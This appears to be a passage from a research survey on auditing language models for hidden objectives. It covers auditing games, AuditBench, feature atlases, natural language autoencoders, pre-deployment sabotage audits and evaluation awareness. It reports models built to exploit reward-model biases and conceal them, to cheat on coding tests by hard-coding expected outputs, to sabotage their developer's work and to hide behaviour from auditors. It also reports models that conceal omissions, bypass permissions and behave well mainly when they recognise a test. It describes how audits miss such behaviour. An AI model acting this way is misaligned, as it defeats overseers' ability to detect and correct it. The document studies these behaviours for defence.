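When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. In an auditing game, researchers remove this doubt by training a model to behave in a particular way. Auditors who do not know what the behaviour is then try to find it.

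*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a well-known game in which auditors investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits reward models. These are the models that score answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the Haiku model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, auditors have to find both the odd habits and their common cause. Three of the four human teams succeeded.

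People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh every time, so researchers can run the same audit many times, with and without a tool, and compare how often the agent wins.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on this game. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, these tools led it to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the target.

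A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. More attempts alone could explain a rise of this size. If runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed about 43% of the time, since $1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$. However, the system that pools the findings still has to pick out the right answer.

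Anthropic described interpretability tools and searching the training data as key to winning. Later work makes it less clear what the SAE contributed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. They worry that the successful SAE was essentially a complicated way of searching for those documents. An outside auditor usually can't train such an SAE, because they have no access to the developer's training data, and a developer who can train one can also search the data directly.

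Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it, so the win rates may not carry over to other targets. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways that a person would not, so a tool that fails to help the agent might still help a human auditor.

### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

AuditBench has 56 target models, since a single target cannot show which tools help in general. The models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every answer. Others appear only in specific situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

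Sheshadri and colleagues (March 2026) taught half of the models with example conversations and the other half with 40,000 documents each that describe PRISM-4's behaviour. After this training, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those taught with conversations on about 9%. The team then used two methods to train the models to hide the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the model imitate answers with the confessions edited out. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalises the original confessions, and it produced models that were harder to audit.

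The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a run succeeds if a judge model decides that any of them describes the behaviour. The table gives the success rate over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model for each set-up.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
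| Text completion, with varied prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with varied prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's answer. None of these methods needs access to activations.

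Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that SAE labels brought little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. The other tools that read or change activations had mixed results. Activation oracles were among the best, and did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models taught with documents and trained with SFT, the average success rate across all five such tools, including the SAE, was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models taught with conversations and trained with SFT, it was about 34% with or without the tools. On the KTO models, it was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

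The SAE tool's design may explain part of its poor performance. It takes no input from the agent and covers only the 50 generic prompts, so the agent cannot use it to examine a suspicious conversation. A feature tied to a narrow situation may never activate on those prompts. For example, none of the activation tools helped to expose the model that praises Anthropic researchers. User sampling with varied prompts exposed the two SFT versions in 15 and 14 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Goodfire's SAE is also for the original Llama, so it might have no feature for a concept introduced by later training.

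### Labels about regulation and labels about programming

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. For the version taught with documents and trained with SFT, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. After reading labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the model showed a bias specifically against AI regulation.

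This is the clearest success for feature labels in AuditBench, but the count should be interpreted with some caution. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gain this large less than 1% of the time, but Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison for 56 models and picked this one as an illustration. They had also tuned the filter on 12 of the models, including this one. The content of the labels is better evidence that they helped, because it matches the questions the agent then asked. Other tools worked better on the same model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and text completion and prefilling with varied prompts each did so in 15.

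A second model cheats on programming problems that have no solution. It writes code that returns the expected answers to the test cases and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE tool produced accurate and relevant labels, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agents then asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding. They missed the behaviour because they did not give the model an impossible problem and check whether its code just returned the expected answers.

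Both sets of labels named the right subject but not what the model did wrong. For regulation, the subject was nearly enough to find the bias, because anyone who asks the model for its views on AI laws will see it. The subject was less useful for programming, where there are thousands of possible faults and this one appears only when a problem has no solution. An agent that knew how models commonly cheat at programming might have guessed the fault from the labels. In Anthropic's steering tests, the label "Gender bias awareness" similarly gave the feature's topic but not the direction of its effect.

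### Why agents waste good evidence

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they had also tested the tools without an agent. In one such test, a judge model is told the hidden behaviour, reads each output and decides whether it would point an investigator in the right direction. The judge's task is much easier than finding the behaviour from scratch. A judge that has been told about the cheating can recognise that labels about programming contests matter, while an agent gets them among many other labels, with nothing to mark them as relevant.

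In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses without knowing the answer. This comes closer to a real audit, but the model cannot follow up a guess or be misled by a long investigation. Good results on either test therefore do not guarantee that a tool will help.

The agents often made little use of their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they had text completion but no second model to write the prompts, they never called it. With prefilling, they tended to start the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway. Both tools were far more useful when a second model wrote many varied prompts, even though the agents had the same access to the target.

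Tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. Feature labels carry the same risk, because a list of labels from 50 prompts covers many subjects, and at most a few relate to the hidden behaviour.

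Finally, agents misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described it becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The results with Claude Haiku 4.5 are therefore a poor guide to what a stronger model or a human expert could do with the same list of labels.

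The planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. This kind of narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. On the other hand, Llama also has odd behaviours that were not planted, and an agent that reports one gets no credit.

### Reusing labels across models

An auditor cannot tell from a list of active features which ones are normal. For example, labels about regulation might appear for any model that introduces itself as an AI. Each new model also needs a new SAE and new labels. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) try to solve both problems by training a single dictionary on several models at once.

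Their atlas has 65,536 features and covers four reference models. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of model $i$ on text $x$, then

$$z(x) = E\big(h_1(x), \dots, h_4(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{h}_i(x) = D_i\, z(x)$$

The encoder $E$ turns the four activations into one list of feature strengths, $z(x)$, and $D_i$ contains the decoder directions for model $i$. A language model writes labels for the features, and Wu and Che treat these as hypotheses to check against new examples, altered prompts and interventions. This work happens once. To audit a new model, they leave the encoder alone and fit only a new set of decoder directions, $D_\star$, so that $D_\star z(x)$ comes as close as possible to the new model's activation $h_\star(x)$. They then take the part that the atlas misses,

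$$r(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star\, z(x)$$

and train a second, smaller dictionary on it.

The new model's activations do not affect $z(x)$. An atlas feature fires according to how the four reference models respond to a text, so its label alone is not evidence about the new model. Wu and Che count the label as evidence only if something connects the feature to the new model. For example, the new model may have a strong decoder direction for the feature, or changing the feature may change the behaviour in question.

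They tested the method on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using an atlas for each that excluded that model. They trained each model to pursue three hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into its answers. For each objective, they ranked the features of a second dictionary by how much more each one fired on answers that showed the behaviour than on control answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs, three for each model. On Mistral, the best feature for the planted objective ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models.

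The ranking uses prompts already known to bring out the behaviour. An auditor who has these prompts can read the model's answers and would easily notice the mousse. AuditBench's agents had to find such prompts themselves. The lead over the other methods is also small in practice, since reading 12 labels takes only a few minutes longer than reading one.

The reused labels did not reveal the planted objectives either. The relevant features were in the second dictionary, whose features need new labels for every audit. The atlas helps by filtering out familiar material, so an auditor does not have to search through thousands of ordinary features for whatever is peculiar to the new model.

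Wu and Che also suppressed the six highest-ranked directions while the models wrote, and the rate at which the planted objectives appeared fell from 100% to zero. This is good evidence that the directions affect the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they affect nothing else. The control answers never mentioned the objectives, so their rate could not fall, and Wu and Che warn that such interventions can make answers generic.

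The method also found behaviour that nobody had planted. The atlas without Qwen rebuilt Qwen's activations poorly, and the second dictionary contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest and restricting individual rights in the name of public order. In one set of test prompts, Qwen refused every political question, and in another it framed every social issue in terms of law and order. Suppressing these features lowered the rates from 100% to 64% and 42%, while 100 answers about subjects such as mathematics and recipes were essentially unaffected.

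This shows that Qwen differs from the four models in that atlas, all trained in the West. If the atlas had covered another Chinese model, the same features might have been in it and gone unnoticed. A fault that all the atlas models share would also look normal.

### Free text in place of labels

An NLA needs no list of features, because it describes each activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs in Anthropic's game about reward models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They used the same layer for both and trained them on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents.

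Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause even without access to the target's training data. SAEs did not reliably raise the win rate in any set-up. Their labels pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature represented the idea of a reward model's bias. In a typical win with the NLA, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, ran the NLA over the answer and found text describing the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases.

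The NLA had an advantage over an SAE because it began as a copy of the target. The target had learned about the Oxford study from the invented documents, and the NLA's training seems to have brought this knowledge out. The advantage is legitimate, since an auditor with a real model's weights could do the same, but the method is limited to people with access to the weights and a large computing budget.

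The researchers also knew which layer to use, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the target's habits but not their common cause. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which the original rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against their own grades for 22 reports.

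NLAs mainly helped agents connect a habit with its cause. They did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. They also added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining data, since agents often found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises when it is being tested, a behaviour that no one had planted. They read the NLA's text for 50 random tokens in each transcript. Signs of recognition appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. No one can observe what the model believed, but the signs became more frequent when the researchers steered it towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic.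 Such recognition matters for every audit that relies on behaviour, and it is why METR (2026) doubts the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment of this model.

### False claims in NLA text

NLA text contains many false statements. One NLA, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were also more often right when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise reading for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

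When a feature label misleads, the error lies in the label, because whether the feature fires is a simple calculation that the auditor can trust. Anyone can check the label against the passages on which the feature fires. An NLA, by contrast, may write something that the activation does not contain, and there is no set of passages to check it against. The researchers deleted single claims from the NLA's text and measured how much worse it then rebuilt the activation. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

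NLAs are also slow. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running one on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and those in real audits are often longer. An SAE can process every token in these transcripts. An auditor could use feature labels to choose which parts to read with an NLA, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test this.

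In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3 8B on tasks that resemble parts of an audit. They asked Qwen to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's text than when it read the original document. Its activations therefore contain information that it does not use when asked directly. The test would show less for a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when both read only the documents.

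Another task was to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated the right option on every question except the last, where it indicated a wrong one. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the hint had influenced it. A judge read the NLA's text and tried to tell these cases from ordinary mistakes. The results did not improve after the first 100 training steps, even with longer training and changes to the NLA. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint. This fits Anthropic's finding that tools for reading activations did not help agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

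To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing also spent the last 50 training steps having a judge reward claims that were true of the text and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA's descriptions became vague. The original NLA had attributed an announcement about a Korean language programme, which mentioned Cornell gift cards, to groups at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version supervised throughout wrote of a "likely university setting", which is unlikely to be false but gives an auditor little information.

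Training for longer can also make an NLA less useful. All the scores improved over the first 100 steps, but the scores on mathematical reasoning and the period of a book later fell, even as the NLA got better at rebuilding activations. The training objective rewards whatever helps to rebuild an activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. SAE training has the same weakness because it also rewards reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing compared versions of the NLA only with each other, so their results do not show whether feature labels would have done better on these tasks.

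### Audits that read only transcripts

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of Anthropic's main tests of its own auditing and describes no SAE features or labels. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, starting from about 700 sets of instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the agent's reports and transcripts.

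The human auditor classified all five models correctly, and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, the agent had flagged clear sabotage in individual conversations, including statements of intent. The summary omitted these examples because all five models also misbehaved in many other ways. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

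This resembles the failures in AuditBench, where agents had relevant evidence but did not use it. A longer list of feature labels would not have solved the problem, since the evidence was already in plain words. Labels might be more useful against a sabotaging model that hides its intentions, but Treutlein and colleagues did not train their models to hide anything. They expect that subtle underperformance, which looks like an honest mistake in any one conversation, would be much harder to catch.

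Sheshadri and colleagues also found an accidental fault in AuditBench when they had a language model search 11,060 of their agents' transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target had added an invented user reply to the end of its own answer. Nearly all of these targets were KTO models. The cause was an error in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

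## Using labels to explain a particular response

An auditor who wants to know what produced a puzzling response can list the features that were active when the model wrote it, read their labels and work out a possible explanation. Anthropic does this before releasing its models, and the labels have suggested plausible explanations for some worrying behaviour. But in a test with more than a thousand cases, an AI agent that could read feature labels was no better at predicting what would change a response than an agent that saw only the conversation.

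### From a response to an explanation

The auditor first chooses which tokens to examine. Features that fire just before the response begins may have shaped it, but those that fire partway through may only reflect what the model has already written.

The next step is to choose the features. Taking the ones that fire most strongly is simple but can mislead, as the Kobe Bryant example showed. An alternative is to use the gradient, as Guo and colleagues did to predict the effects of ablation. For small changes, the contribution of feature $i$ to an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the response's opening words, is roughly

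$$f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every feature at a layer. Anthropic used gradients to find causally important features in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A system card is a report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities and safety tests.

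The auditor then reads the labels and states an explanation, which can be about what the model represented, what caused its response, or both. "The model represented the search results as fake" describes the activations and requires only that a feature fired and that its label is accurate. "The model left out the search results because it represented them as fake" also implies that the model would otherwise have reported them, which labels alone cannot establish.

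### Search results that Claude left out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a worked example. During a test by an automated auditor, an early version of the model searched for news about interpretability research. The auditor supplied invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. Claude mentioned none of these results, which the user could not see, and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field based on what it already knew.

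Anthropic examined the transcript with an SAE of about three million features. The search results activated a feature for prompt injections, which are instructions or false information planted to manipulate a model. Another feature, labelled "ignoring prompt injections", fired before and during the answer. Features labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active. Anthropic concluded that Claude had correctly recognised the results as planted, which may have been why it left them out, and that it internally regarded the omission as a form of concealment.

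The explanation about prompt injections is plausible, partly because a relevant feature fired before the answer began. Anthropic also had an independent reason to suspect it, since it trains Claude to ignore suspicious tool outputs. The labels therefore supported an existing hypothesis. A direct test would have been to replace the scandal with ordinary news in the same format and see whether Claude reported it.

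Anthropic also monitored the features on a random sample of training transcripts and found the same pattern in several of them. In one, Claude silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals while the "holding back" feature fired. This shows that the features tend to accompany the behaviour, but not that they cause it. Separately, Anthropic had the model write analyses of the original transcript as if they were part of a web document. Many of these described the search results as an attack, and 12 of 30 mentioned that Claude's silence could count as deceptive. Anthropic could therefore have reached much the same conclusions without feature labels.

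The evidence that Claude regarded its answer as concealment is weaker. The "fake explanations" feature fired while Claude was writing a misleading account, and anyone who had seen the search results could tell it was misleading. The feature may have responded to the misleading text rather than to an intention to mislead.

Another feature in the same SAE shows how the wording of a label can affect the way people interpret a feature's activity. Anthropic described it as representing fraud or deception, because it fires on descriptions of scams and promotes words such as "fake" and "disguise". It also fired when users asked Claude to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude regarded the roleplay as deceptive. But many of the scams that activate the feature involve someone assuming a false identity, so it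 may represent pretending to be someone else. With a label like "assumed identities", its activity during roleplay would not have seemed worrying.

### Evaluation awareness in two Claude models

Anthropic tested its labels more thoroughly when it studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test reveals little about how it will behave in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examines whether recognising a test could also affect the model's behaviour when it didn't mention it.

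The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and listed the features whose activity had increased most on tests for misbehaviour. A feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets of tests, third on one and fifth on the other. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text were also on the lists. An automated pipeline had written most of the labels, but the researchers wrote their own for the features that interested them most. They had to use judgement to choose those features, because the same lists included "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" and "Sexual/NSFW roleplay".

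The researchers then steered Claude away from ten labelled features and four vectors made from pairs of contrasting prompts, using 100 scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. Without steering, Claude mentioned being tested in over 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Steering against each of the 14 vectors reduced these mentions, and some of the vectors also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering ten random features at the same strength as the labelled ones caused no misbehaviour.

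Eight or nine cases in 100 are very unlikely to be due to chance, since random features produced none in 1,000. But most vectors had a smaller effect or none. The random features are also a fair comparison only for the labelled features, because the strength of the other four vectors varied. The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose by one or a few cases in 50 on a test of research sabotage, but did not rise on a test about financial crimes.

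Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and even the steered model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

These experiments are good evidence that some of the directions affect behaviour, but they don't show that the labels are right. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make Claude worse at recognising wrongdoing as well as tests. In one transcript, though, Claude trained a model on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while the feature was suppressed and stated that this broke the rules, so it had recognised the wrongdoing. Anthropic could not rule out a similar objection, that its vectors might mix evaluation awareness with ethics, but thought it unlikely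 given the text that activates the features.

The features explained much less about individual responses. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, feature activity only weakly predicted which ones would be misaligned. A feature can therefore affect the overall rate of misbehaviour but poorly explain why a particular response went wrong.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, then repeated the steering experiments with somewhat different vectors and tests. Steering increased misbehaviour only slightly in a few settings, and steering with random features sometimes had similar effects. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness had noticeably less influence on this model, although by the end of training the model mentioned being tested about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

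Anthropic makes similar claims about what Claude represents in later system cards. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic now also uses NLAs to examine what Claude represents. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4.6's refusal to blackmail an engineer.

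### How CHIVE tests an explanation

Nobody knows the true cause of most responses, so it is hard to check an explanation directly. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses an indirect test, based on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict how the response would change if the prompt were different. The paper's pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and measures which edits to the prompt change it.

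One of its cases began when a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

$$\mathrm{randomNum}(\mathit{max}, \mathit{min}) = \lfloor \mathrm{random}() \times \mathit{max} \rfloor + \mathit{min}$$

Here random() returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

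To find such cases, CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. For each case, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behaviour in a single response. An investigating agent, also Claude Opus 4.6, then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model writes 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the same question about each one. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline keeps only cases that score at least 8 out of 10.

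For randomNum, the results pointed to the parameter names:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
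| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

Names that suggest the limits of a range seem to mislead Gemma, especially as a pair. The rest of the script makes little difference.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims for other models to judge, each of the form "this edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out edits that fell in between. The claim about renaming both parameters is therefore true, while the one about showing the function alone is false.

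They did not use the agent's written explanations as correct answers, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. In the randomNum case, for example, the agent treated the bug-finding edit as evidence against the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism to be helpful, even though the edit halved the error rate. This edit could not become a claim of either kind because the change was 44 points.

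Language models then removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects did not recur, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims, 682 of them true and 612 false.

### Labels against the transcript alone

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. With the SAE tool, it chose up to 32 token positions per call and received the 15 strongest features at each, with their labels from Neuronpedia. It could read up to 5 × 32 × 15 = 2,400 entries per claim. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles and NLAs in the same way.

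They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also repeated the test with two other predictors:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and SAE labels | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
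| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and the SAE labels and NLA text made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. With Opus as the predictor, changing the number of calls or positions made no reliable difference. Neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve each tool's prompts and settings. The tools also did not help when the target was Qwen3 8B, even when it reasoned before answering, or on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

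The labels changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones. In about three-quarters of these changes, Opus switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. From these figures, the labels lowered its accuracy by about seven points on true claims and raised it by about three on false ones. The labels made Opus more likely to reject a claim, but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

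Inaccurate labels may have been part of the problem. Meng and colleagues checked random features from an SAE for the same model by hand and found that few had accurate Neuronpedia labels. The strongest features on a transcript may be better labelled than random ones, but many of their labels were probably still wrong or vague. The tool also ranked features by strength rather than estimated influence, so it may have left out the ones that mattered most. However, activation oracles and NLAs didn't help either, and they use neither SAE features nor Neuronpedia labels.

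### The missing causal link

To predict whether an edit will matter, the predictor needs to know how one part of the prompt is connected to the behaviour. The tools nearly always described that part and the behaviour, which the predictor could usually see in the transcript anyway, but they hardly ever stated the connection. Karvonen and colleagues checked this in the NLA's output, which is easier to read than a list of features. The passages that the predictor chose to read stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token of the transcripts raised the share to 1.2%.

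Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, they predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript improved the prediction by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

SAE labels are even less suited to stating a causal link, because each label describes one feature and not how features are related. Suppose a feature labelled "numerical ranges" fired on the names "max" and "min" and again on Gemma's wrong answer. This would fit the correct explanation and the idea that the animation code caused the error equally well, and only the experiments rule out the second.

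A description can also be accurate and still suggest the wrong cause. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. A famous streamer has that name, and the NLA described the model as producing examples of famous streamers. But "xqc" was also the default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and changing that value eliminated the behaviour. The predictor estimated a 0.56 probability that this edit would matter when it had only the transcript. Given the NLA's output as well, its estimate fell to 0.32.

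Training a model on the results of earlier experiments may be a better way to predict the effects of edits. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the results of experiments on itself, it predicted the results of new cases about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Llama 3.1 8B did just as well when they trained it on the same results, so Qwen probably improved by learning how it typically behaves, not through any special access to its own activations.

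### Beliefs and causes

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss whether it undermines the use of these tools in Anthropic's system cards. Their main points in the tools' defence are that the behaviour examined in system cards is usually more complex than CHIVE's coding mistakes and odd story choices, and that the claims in the cards are often about what the model believed, not about what would have changed its response.

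More complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal representations. CHIVE provides no evidence for this, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that failing on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones. They could test the idea on the 1,196 claims their pipeline also produced about how Qwen3 8B behaves in simulated scenarios related to alignment, but they report results for the tools only on the more ordinary conversations.

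The point about beliefs is stronger. One of the cited claims from recent system cards is that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". CHIVE cannot test such a claim because it measures what changes a response, not what the model represented while writing it. Knowing that a model represents its own actions as concealment could be useful even if that representation did not cause them.

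But many claims about beliefs matter because of what they imply about causes. The system card also says that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". As Karvonen and colleagues point out, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise. Similarly, Anthropic responded to the missing search results by calling for more research into how it trains Claude to resist prompt injections, which makes most sense if that training led to the omission. Readings taken after the model has acted are even weaker evidence, because representing a past deception may be quite different from intending to deceive.

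Karvonen and colleagues add that investigators often focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may carry more information than the average reading in CHIVE. This focus could make the tools look better in practice, but it also makes coincidences more likely. With 15 features per token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens yields 15,000 labels, and a few will probably look significant whatever the model was doing. Checking how often the same features fire on similar transcripts without the behaviour would help identify these coincidences.

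It would also help to compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, which most case studies in system cards do not do. Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar on four published cases in which NLAs had suggested a cause for a model's odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five guesses, repeating this ten times per model. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. These results concern NLAs, but they suggest that finding a plausible explanation is often easier than showing that it is right.

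CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change them, so its results do not weaken the evidence from steering in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study. In that study, labels helped researchers choose what to steer, and they then tested whether it mattered by steering it. When an auditor can edit the prompt, testing an explanation directly is also cheap. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Claude, plus the cost of running the target model. Feature labels are most useful when no prompt edit can cleanly test the explanation, for example when an auditor wants to know whether unspoken evaluation awareness drove a response. In those cases, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

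## Using labels to debug a model

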